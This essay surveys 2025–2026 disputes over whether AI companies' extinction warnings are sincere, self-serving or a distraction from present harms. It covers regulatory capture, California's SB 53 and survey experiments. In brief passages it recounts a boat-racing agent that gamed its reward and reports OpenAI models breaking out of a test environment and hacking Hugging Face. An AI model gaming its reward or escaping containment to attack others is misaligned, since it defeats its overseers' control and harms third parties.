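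Events in September 2026 were a rough natural test of the claim that fear of AI attracts investors. Coxon's resignation frightened many people, and if the claim were right, it should have been a good time to sell shares. On 11 September, however, Altman said that OpenAI would scrap the stock-market listing it had planned for the year because of "everything happening with [AI] safety". Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, quotes him calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public". Anthropic still filed to go public on 26 October, as Fortune reported that month in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* One company's delay is weak evidence, and Altman may have had other reasons for it, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that alarm is good for the share price.

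Some investors complain that warnings about AI are bad for business. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker accused Amodei of turning the public against AI and so increasing opposition to data centres around the United States. Amodei answered that the public's hostility came mainly from a "crisis of trust", and that the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they had promised. If Baker is right, Amodei's warnings work poorly as advertising, at least to the public.

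Josh Marshall changed his emphasis during the same week in September, in two articles for Talking Points Memo, the political site he edits. In *Inside a Perfect Storm*, he recalled that many observers had long seen talk of extinction as part of the "AI hype machine". He admitted that he could not evaluate the danger, but concluded that this "isn't just marketing hype", because many of the people developing the technology are seriously worried. Hours later, in *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, he wrote that left-leaning critics were reflexively dismissing Coxon as another attempt to scare people. He thought they might be right, but that the response suited their assumptions a little too well. Marcus rejects Coxon's forecast but still treats him as a useful witness to what staff at the two companies believe, because Coxon had worked at them for about three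 years in total.

### How fear could keep competitors out

The theory of regulatory capture predates the dispute over AI. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly serves it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes him in its account of how technology companies turn public fears into "private moats". *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) lists ways capture can happen without bribery: companies know more than the officials who regulate them, people move between jobs in industry and government, and large firms influence which problems reach the agenda. The industry also has a strong incentive to follow an obscure rule closely, while voters have many other concerns.

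Another economist, Bruce Yandle, made the point most relevant to AI in a 1983 article. He observed that the same regulation often attracts one group with moral reasons and another with financial ones, according to Ballotpedia's *Bootleggers and Baptists*. His example was limits on the sale of alcohol, such as the Sunday bans mentioned in Reason's *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Baptists wanted the limits because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained customers when bars closed. Both groups could favor the same limits without ever having met. Yandle later concluded that social regulation lasts when "two distinctly different groups" demand it, as quoted in Rick Reviews Books' *Author Interview* (2014).

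Applied to AI, the process would go roughly like this:

1. Safety advocates, in the role of the Baptists, sincerely warn the public about a danger.
2. Lawmakers want to respond but know little about the technology, so they ask the leading companies for advice.
3. The companies recommend rules that they can live with, often rules that they already follow.
4. Complying costs about the same whether a company is large or small.
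5. Small competitors give up, or never start.
6. The public loses interest, and the companies go on helping officials to revise the rules.

The fourth step causes most of the harm, because compliance takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose that the lawyers, tests and reports needed to comply with a law cost $5 million a year. A company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, and a startup with revenue of $10 million would spend 50%. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) made this argument about AI soon after the heads of Google and OpenAI had asked for more regulation, and warned that such appeals could entrench the two companies. Lawmakers can reduce the effect by exempting small companies. If the same law applied only to companies with revenue above $500 million, the startup would pay nothing, and no company would pay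 more than 1% of its revenue.

Yandle's model does not discredit the Baptists, who may be right about drink. The comparison also doesn't fit AI companies exactly, because the bootlegger escapes the law, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic would have to obey the rules it asked for. It would gain only if those rules hurt its competitors more than they hurt it.

Other industries may try to capture the same regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, all of whom have political influence. If these groups captured the regulator, it would probably hold AI back, which would hurt the AI companies.

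Capture also worries some people who take the danger from AI seriously. In *AI regulation is unsafe*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the AI researcher Richard Ngo said he did not think supporters of regulation against existential risk had thought much about how capture might make that risk worse. In Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), Matthew Petti argues that fear of superintelligence is already making AI less transparent and more consolidated, which could be true whatever the companies' motives.

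### Clark, Sacks and Amodei in October 2025

The best-known accusation of capture followed an essay by Jack Clark, a former technology journalist who co-founded Anthropic. He published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025) on 13 October, after giving it as a speech at a conference in Berkeley. It compares humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair, but Clark says people who turn the light on AI find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

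Clark called himself an optimist about how far the technology would go and also "deeply afraid". In 2016 he and Amodei, then both at OpenAI, had described an AI agent that learned to play a boat-racing video game. It scored more by circling through the same targets, crashing and catching fire, than by finishing the race. Clark thought the makers of language models faced the same problem, because they too reward a system for something that only roughly matches what they want. He was also afraid because he saw AI tools writing parts of the software used to build their successors.

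Clark's requests were mild by comparison. He wanted the industry to listen more, especially to labour groups and religious leaders, and he urged the public to force companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems. He did not ask for licences or for limits on who could build AI. His statement that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things" fits the accusation better. He expected a crisis and wanted policies ready for it, and whether that was prudent or opportunistic depends on whether the danger is real.

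David Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", according to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said that Anthropic had turned to state law only because Congress was slow, and compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine. He also argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could help "the entire ecosystem", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

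Others soon joined in, several of them with money at stake. Reid Hoffman, whose firm Greylock had invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys". Elon Musk, who owned a competitor, endorsed Sacks, a venture capitalist. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, also reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of using its influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country". Sacks denied targeting Anthropic and pointed out that the White House had just approved its Claude app for government use.

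Amodei answered on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He listed the company's government contracts, praised Trump's AI plan, and defended its record on legislation. He also said that harming startups would make no sense, because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. That is a good answer for startups that build products on Claude, but regulatory capture would threaten those that train competing models, which are less likely to be major customers. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* called the statement "clearly designed to calm investors". If so, Anthropic's warnings had helped to start a quarrel that made its investors nervous, which would count against the charge that the warnings were a sales pitch.

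### The rules Anthropic supported and opposed

The dispute centred on California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed at the end of September 2025. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill and said it would require developers of the most powerful models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. Developers that broke their published commitments would face fines. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and Amodei says it exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He adds that Anthropic itself proposed an early version of this exemption.

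Sacks's claim about damage to startups looks wrong on the evidence of SB 53. Anthropic asked lawmakers to leave startups out of the law, which a company that wanted to crush them would not do. The law plainly applied to Anthropic, whose revenue was then running at about $7 billion a year.

The law could still have helped Anthropic in another way. The company said that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and several competitors already followed, so Anthropic would have to change little to comply. It also worried that, without a law, laboratories might cut back on safety and disclosure in order to compete. Preventing this would protect the public, but it would also keep careful companies from losing business to less careful ones. Any gain for Anthropic would therefore have come at the expense of other large AI companies, which were not eager for the law. Anthropic was the only major AI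 company to support it publicly, and OpenAI said only after the bill had passed that it could "live with it".

Anthropic wanted the rules to become stricter later. It called 10^26 operations an "acceptable starting point" that might miss some powerful models, and asked for more detailed disclosure and for regulators to be able to update the rules. Critics worried about regulatory capture have reason to watch such updates, since lawmakers can narrow an exemption once the public stops paying attention. A fixed computing threshold also covers more developers every year as computing becomes cheaper, though the revenue exemption would still protect small ones.

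Sacks had a somewhat better case on the moratorium that Congress considered in 2025, which would have forbidden states to regulate AI for ten years. Anthropic opposed it. Sacks objects to a "patchwork" of state laws, and the fixed costs of complying with fifty different laws would hurt a startup more than Anthropic. But Amodei said that he too preferred one national standard and opposed the moratorium because it offered none. The Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. Since 99 senators shared the wish to keep state laws, it is hard to believe that a single company was "principally responsible" for it.

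Anthropic's position on China is the one that most closely matches its commercial interest. Amodei wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips to Chinese data centres, which would slow some of Anthropic's competitors. He cites national security, and says Anthropic gave up significant revenue by refusing to sell its services to Chinese-controlled companies. Security and commercial interest may both motivate the position.

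The argument resumed in August 2026, when Baker said on a podcast co-hosted by Sacks that, according to several people, Amodei had suggested Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks then accused Amodei of wanting "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers and are notorious for their queues. Amodei said Anthropic tried hard to propose rules that slowed the leading companies and gave smaller ones an advantage, through exemptions based on revenue, training costs or a model's abilities.

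Kahn thinks Sacks offers a false choice between safety rules and competition. San Francisco regulates its restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000 of them, although large chains probably find the rules easier to follow. But opening a restaurant costs far less than training a leading AI model. The price of computing power would keep nearly everyone out of the top of the AI industry even without regulation.

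Regulation could do more harm to open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. Once a developer has released one, other companies can offer it cheaply, and a strict law could stop them. In September 2026, when cheap Chinese models were competing with Claude and ChatGPT, the investor Roger McNamee accused Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting the government to ban open-source products in the name of safety. Legum quotes him as saying that the two companies were "in a panic mode". McNamee cited no document or proposal that asked for a ban, and Amodei had said a month earlier that the rules should "leave room for open-weights models". Future bills will show which of them was right. A rule that only a company in full control of its model could satisfy would effectively ban open-weight models.

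In September 2026, Amodei proposed a slowdown, asking the leading companies to agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked AI progress. The leaders would lose ground if the limits applied only to them, because others could catch up, but they would keep their lead if the limits applied to everyone. Competitors that agree to limit what they produce are acting somewhat like a cartel, even when they have an excellent reason. The proposal therefore supports the critics' charge more than SB 53 did.

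### Ng on incentives

Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, explains alarm about AI through incentives that require no plan. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, his Halloween 2024 letter in The Batch, includes familiar ones, such as burdening competitors and exciting investors. It adds that frightening statements attract attention easily and let a company or a politician play the saviour. New rules also create customers for anyone who sells help with compliance, and Ng saw this kind of conflict of interest in a prominent backer of SB 1047, an earlier California bill.

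He then describes how a person might drift into alarmism. They make a mild remark about the dangers of AI and receive praise, so they make a stronger one. After a few rounds they feel bound to stay consistent with what they have said, a tendency psychologists call commitment and consistency bias.

This is a plausible account of how a sincere person might come to exaggerate, but Ng names nobody it has happened to and doesn't say how common it is. The same bias would affect people who reassure, since a researcher who has spent years telling applauding audiences that the fears are science fiction would also find it awkward to change course. Ng concedes that any particular person's motives are "hard to guess", and says he usually prefers to argue about what a policy would do. He also discloses his own interest as a strong supporter of open-source AI.

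### Alexander's rebuttal

In October 2026 Alexander called all of these accusations "clearly false", including the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. He gave three reasons, some stronger than others.

He first argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He points to the 2024 survey of AI researchers, most of whom were academics. Yoshua Bengio, who hadn't worked for a major AI company, turned to activism in 2023, and Geoffrey Hinton did the same after leaving one. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit and later estimated a 50% chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level. Meanwhile, Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried.

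This refutes the idea that the companies invented the fear and that only their employees repeat it. LeCun's example also shows that owning an AI company doesn't reliably lead a person to warn about AI. "Just as concerned" slightly overstates the evidence, because Alexander gives no matching survey of company staff. The larger problem is that Yandle's theory predicts sincere, unpaid Baptists, so finding many of them isn't evidence for or against the presence of bootleggers.

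Alexander's second reason is that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. He cites Amodei's discussion of superintelligence in 2013 and a podcast from July 2017, when Amodei was an ordinary employee at OpenAI. Amodei feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped to persuade them to cooperate. That year Amodei hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body modelled on NATO. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to the question of how to raise more money.

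This is Alexander's best evidence. Amodei's 2026 call for companies to coordinate closely resembles what he wanted nine years earlier, when he had no company to protect and no cheap Chinese competitors to fear. The resemblance counts against McNamee's suspicion that the idea came from panic, and against Ball's suggestion that the industry sold a story and then came to believe it, at least in Amodei's case. If Hedley remembers Brockman's reaction correctly, it also suggests that the executive most interested in money did not see the warnings as a way to raise it.

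Amodei's record shows that he didn't make up his fears to sell Claude, but a long-held belief can still be put to new uses. His record doesn't explain why Anthropic publicises those fears when it does, or why the company favours one remedy over another that would cost it more. People who had long expected AI to become immensely powerful were also the most likely to found AI companies, so belief and profit would go together even if neither had corrupted the other.

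The third reason is that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". Telling a government that a product is dangerous invites it to restrict the product, and a company that simply wanted more sales would have safer ways to get them. Events give this some support. Anthropic's warnings made it an enemy in the White House, and in June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to the company's Fable 5 model, though the warnings may not have been the cause.

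But companies do adopt bad strategies, so a plan's stupidity is only modest evidence that nobody is following it. A strategy can also be bad for an industry but good for one company in it, if customers and officials come to see that company as the responsible one. And Ng's version of the charge doesn't require a strategy, because a researcher can gain followers from each warning without following a plan.

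### A sincere belief that pays

Alexander's evidence refutes the accusation that the fear is a hoax, but it is much weaker against the view that the fear is real and also convenient for the companies. Seymour, who puts forward the second view, notes that people naturally ask why anyone would build a machine that they think has a 10% chance of killing everyone. The builders answer that if conscientious people don't build it, worse people will, so the risk, as Seymour says, becomes their justification for building it.

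Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, makes the same point from a friendlier position. Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has counted Alexander among his heroes since he was a teenager. "SURA" stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the view that people who think their AI company is being reckless should resign and tell the world. Alexander opposes this as general advice and wants to preserve a "plan C", in which the more careful companies build powerful AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it at the last possible moment. Buterin compares this with the openly domineering plans of some American technology entrepreneurs. He says the two are very different in tone, but both amount to arguing that "we are the good guys", so we should get there first.

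This can be a problem even if nobody is lying, because a person who sincerely holds the belief will act much like one who only wants to win the race, until the two aims conflict. To describe the prize for winning, Marshall's *Monitoring the AI Apocalypse*, in Talking Points Memo, imagines the United States handing the Manhattan Project to a few private firms and offering a trillion dollars to whichever built the bomb first.

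The most useful evidence therefore comes from cases where the two aims conflicted. Coxon gave up his shares. Anthropic supported a law that applied to it but not to its smallest competitors. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. Yet when Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Legum found no substantive sign that Anthropic was reining in its own models. Amodei could reply that stopping alone would only give the lead to someone less careful, which may well be true but also lets Anthropic keep its revenue.

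## AI ethics advocates: the charge of distraction they make and the charges they face

Many AI ethics advocates think that talk of human extinction diverts attention, money and laws from present harms, even when the speaker is sincere and has nothing to gain. Investors, engineers and politicians accuse the ethics advocates themselves of alarmism, and call their warnings about bias, job losses and data centres' water use a panic or a political programme.

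### The distraction argument

In June 2023, four weeks after the extinction statement, the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price, who wrote partly in reply, quotes its claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) identifies two main reasons in the editorial. The first is that stories of all-powerful AI encourage countries to race to develop it, which brings the companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. The second is that these stories let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risk.

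Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, objects on moral grounds. In an interview excerpted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she lists people whom AI systems already threaten or harm, including low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people. She says that waiting for a threat that also includes "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that harm to everyone else doesn't matter until then. Roytburg and Miller call this kind of postponement "deferred justice". Whittaker's objection is strong against anyone who wants to wait, but weaker against people who want to deal with both dangers, since extinction would kill low-wage workers too.

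Several critics renewed the argument in autumn 2026. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Timnit Gebru, a co-author of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", said that technology leaders market unreliable systems as "superintelligent" and lobby for "self-policing" to escape liability under existing laws. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complains that those who offer a choice between apocalypse and redemption are asking people to ignore data centres and AI weapons. The Truthdig essay *Discipline and Punish* (2026) adds that the threat of apocalypse misdirects opposition to AI as well as regulation of it.

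Some institutions make a milder version of the distraction charge. A UK House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it would not rule out a catastrophe, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decision-making, takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the "outsized attention" that superintelligence receives.

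Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument roughly like this:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. It helps technology executives dominate policy discussions, where they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It leads companies to frame public discussion around future risks.
4. It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
5. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.
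6. So it distracts from the harm AI does today.

Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so the paper doesn't come from a neutral source. The paper examines whether each of the four effects exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it takes anything away from work on present harms.

On premise 1, investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that growth than fear is. On premise 2, executives also dominated policy discussions about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the dangers. Both replies are reasonable, although neither shows that talk of extinction made no difference.

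The reply to premise 3 is weaker. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. But a company will apologise for an embarrassing product regardless of which issues it prefers to discuss with legislators.

Part of the reply to premise 4 is out of date. Its main evidence was that in 2024 Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) and vetoed SB 1047, which was about catastrophic risk. A year later he signed SB 53, and in December 2025 New York followed with the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to explain how they would handle risks such as loss of control, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Legislators now write laws about the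 dangers that worry safety advocates, but they also still write laws about deepfakes and similar content. Between March and July 2025 at least six states passed laws on AI-generated election material, according to a table in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026).

The argument depends mostly on premise 5, which assumes that attention to one danger is taken from attention to another. Suppose a legislature spends 100 hours a year on AI, 80 of them on present harms. If talk of extinction raises the total to 200 hours and takes up half of them, present harms fall from 80% of the total to 50%, but they get 100 hours instead of 80. If the total stays at 100, the same shift leaves present harms with 30 fewer hours. Critics who point to a falling share also need to show how the total changed.

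Safety advocates usually expect the total to grow. The LessWrong post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* takes that view in its title. Brauner and Chan (2023) argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on present harms also helps against doomsday risks. An independent auditor with legal powers, for example, could look for both discrimination and dangerous capabilities. But some trade-offs are real. Swoboda and colleagues accept that a developer worried about bias might work on cleaning up its training data, which might do nothing to prevent extinction.

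### What happens to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether the argument is true of individual readers. In 2024 they ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. The first, in February, had 3,000 American participants; the second, in May, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, 4,800 Americans. They recruited everyone through the survey platform Prolific and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

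The researchers divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductory texts on one of three topics: AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The fourth, a control group, read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of The New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone.

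Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and job losses, and benefits. In the first study they rated how capable AI was of causing each one. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up probability and severity, so in the second study they asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In the third study they asked all three questions. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three studies, including that existential headlines would reduce concern about immediate harms.

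The headlines did make people more worried about existential risk. On a five-point scale, they raised AI's perceived capability of causing it by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Their effects on how people saw immediate harms were as follows:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change from control group | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
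| AI's capability of causing them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability of causing them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because testing dozens of hypotheses tends to produce a few low p-values by chance. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the only statistically significant change is an increase in concern.

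The drop of 0.42 points is the only result that supports the distraction argument, and it narrowly missed the standard. The larger third study did not reproduce it, which suggests it was due to chance. But that study had no British participants, so it could not have detected an effect confined to Britain.

In the third study, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. Someone picturing the death of everyone would presumably rate that as worse than biased software, so some participants may not have taken the existential outcomes literally.

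The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people care less about bias or jobs, but they can't show the effect of years of such headlines. More importantly, participants can rate both dangers as serious, while foundations and newspapers have to divide limited money and space between them. Premises 1 to 4 are also about investors, executives, companies and politicians, whom the experiments did not study. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, likewise say that the results are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open its effects on funding, agenda-setting and regulation.

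In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The LessWrong post put this less carefully, stating that Hoes had checked the distraction claim and "the claim simply is not true".

### Funders, legislators and newsrooms

Nobody seems to have measured directly whether money for existential risk would otherwise have gone to present harms. Ethics research has kept pace with safety research. Roytburg and Miller counted 2,959 papers purely on ethics and 2,874 purely on safety. Foundations have also kept funding the ethics side. In October 2025, ten of them, led by the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network, announced a $500 million programme called Humanity AI, whose priorities include democracy, education and work. Effective altruist donors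 fund much of the safety work, and they mostly choose between AI, global health and animal welfare. If they had never heard of existential risk, they would probably have given more to malaria nets than to research on biased algorithms.

The evidence on legislators is better. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills that never passed, and used an AI model to record which of 24 risks each document mentioned. Privacy came up in 184 documents, unfair discrimination in 87, and the danger of AI pursuing its own goals against human wishes in 38. Only 10 of those 38 set out detailed measures against that danger.

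Ethics advocates are right that federal policy neglects some present harms. Environmental damage also appeared in 38 documents, with detailed measures in only two, and inequality and worsening jobs appeared in 36. But a risk that appears in under 6% of the documents is unlikely to be the cause of this neglect. The most common subjects are the security of AI systems (332), failures of governance (267) and unreliable technology (261). However, Hung and colleagues count mentions, and one funded law may matter more than fifty bills.

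The charge of distraction is strongest against international bodies. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) describes a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers have documented and the "abstract and mainly hypothetical issues" that dominate some of the most influential international initiatives. Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, for instance, emphasised existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues defend the summit by comparing it to a climate summit, which nobody expects to deal with habitat loss. That defence works only if present harms are addressed in another forum. They had one by 2021, when UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of AI.

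Existential risk was a minor subject in news coverage of AI's negative effects until at least late 2024. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported such effects between January 2022 and October 2024. Societal risks such as job losses and political manipulation appeared in 50.6% of them, and legal and rights-related risks, including discrimination, in 32.9%. Existential risks appeared in 7.2% and environmental risks in 1.9%. The percentages are approximate because a language model classified most of the articles, and its classifications often differed from those of human coders. They also don't show how prominently the stories were placed.

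All this evidence counts against the claim that talk of extinction had pushed present harms off the agenda. But it all predates September 2026, when Coxon's resignation brought extinction far more publicity.

### Andreessen's list of enemies

Marc Andreessen put safety and ethics advocates on the same list, though they may see each other as rivals. In the section of his 2023 manifesto headed "The Enemy", he says a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology has run for sixty years under names including "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He adds that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people.

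Andreessen gives no evidence that these ideas belong to a single campaign, and the people who hold them spent much of 2023 attacking one another. He also raises an alarm of his own in the manifesto, writing that any slowing of AI "will cost lives" and that allowing deaths that AI could have prevented is "a form of murder". AI may well save many lives, but he doesn't say how many or when, so his warning is less specific than most of those he objects to.

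He had argued the case more fully that June in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, where he called the fear of AI a moral panic. The sociologist Stanley Cohen made that term famous in 1972. It means that public alarm about a supposed threat to society's values is out of proportion to any real harm, so whether the charge is right depends on how large the harm is.

Some of the harm that AI ethics advocates describe is beyond dispute. Dutch tax officials, relying partly on an algorithm that scored people for risk, wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) credits investigative journalists with helping to expose it. This case does not show that every other complaint about algorithms is in proportion, but it makes "panic" a poor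 description of the whole field.

### "Woke AI" and censorship

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology that includes the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism. It applies only to government purchases.

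The order's best example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders when it drew them. This evidently refers to Gemini, whose pictures Pichai had disowned in February 2024. Google had tried to make the model show a varied range of people, but did so even where it made no sense, so the order's complaint was fair. Margaret Mitchell, the Hugging Face ethicist, replied in Time magazine that ethical AI was not to blame. She argued that competent ethics work would have started with how people would use the product, and would have distinguished a request for a historical picture from a request for a picture of a doctor.

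Political leanings affect which dangers people emphasise. In the American articles that Allaham and colleagues studied, left-leaning outlets gave most attention to socioeconomic and environmental risks and right-leaning outlets to malicious use, and both used politicised language. Ethics advocates mostly share the concerns of the left-leaning outlets. That is a reason to check their claims carefully, but appearing in a left-leaning outlet doesn't make a claim about data centres or sentencing software less likely to be true.

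Neutrality is also harder to define than the order implies, as shown by the dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people as higher-risk almost twice as often as white people. Its developer answered that a given score meant about the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Both claims were broadly right, and researchers soon proved that an imperfect score generally can't be fair in both senses if the groups reoffend at different rates.

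Suppose that two groups each have 100 defendants, and that 60 in group A and 20 in group B will reoffend. Software that predicts reoffending catches three-quarters of the future reoffenders in each group, and three-quarters of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. It flags 60 people in group A, 15 of them wrongly, and 20 in group B, five of them wrongly. It therefore wrongly flags 15 of the 40 people in group A who won't reoffend, or 37.5%, but only five of the 80 in group B, or about 6%. A developer has to decide which kind of equality matters more, and can't settle that by truth-seeking. Ethics advocates can fairly say that a government that bans "ideological judgments" will end up enforcing its own ideological judgments.

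Andreessen's essay also contains the charge of censorship. He thought that social media companies' rules against hate speech and misinformation had kept expanding, and warned readers not to let the "thought police" do the same to AI. An advocate who supports a label on a fake video isn't a censor, but some of the laws that fear of deepfakes has produced do restrict what people may say. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* lists six state laws from 2025, which require campaigns to disclose their use of AI. A Texas law from 2019 goes further, with a deepfake ban that applies in the 30 days before an election and carries up to a year in prison. Newsom signed deepfake laws in 2024, and a federal judge soon blocked most of one of them as a probable violation of free speech.

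### Ng on tested messages

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), Andrew Ng says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find out which messages will turn it against AI. He writes that a British group ran a large study of this kind and found that warnings of extinction largely failed. Messages about AI in warfare and environmental damage worked better, and messages about job losses and harm to children also moved people to act. Ng tells readers to expect a flood of such messages.

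Ng calls all four subjects serious, but he objects that campaigners choose them for their effect and then exaggerate. Testing messages, however, is common in public health and advertising as well as politics, and it shows only what persuades people. A campaigner who learns that parents worry about chatbots may still tell them the truth. Ng suggests a better test, which is whether a group's position stays consistent or changes with whatever will sway the public at the moment.

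Ethics advocates do well on that test. Gebru and her co-authors wrote about the environmental costs of language models in 2021, before ChatGPT existed and long before the British study. A group that campaigned only about extinction until the polling came in does worse. If such groups now take up data centres and jobs because those subjects poll well, fear of extinction will have brought present harms more attention, the opposite of what the distraction argument implies.

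Ng says that companies which hired too many people during the pandemic now blame AI for layoffs it didn't cause, a practice called "AI washing". In 2025, economists at Yale's Budget Lab found no clear disruption of the American labour market as a whole, but a team at Stanford found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Models have improved a great deal since then, so neither result is much evidence about the next few years.

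He also compares fear of AI to fear of nuclear power, which he says oil companies encouraged and which led to millions of early deaths from dirtier fuels. The example shows that false alarms can kill, but he assumes the fears about AI are false.

### Data centres' electricity and water

Ng writes that people think data centres do far more environmental damage than they do. Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, introduces an interview in which Gebru describes data centres' "devastating environmental toll" and says that they aren't really necessary. Which of them is closer to the truth depends on whether the question is about damage worldwide or in a particular place.

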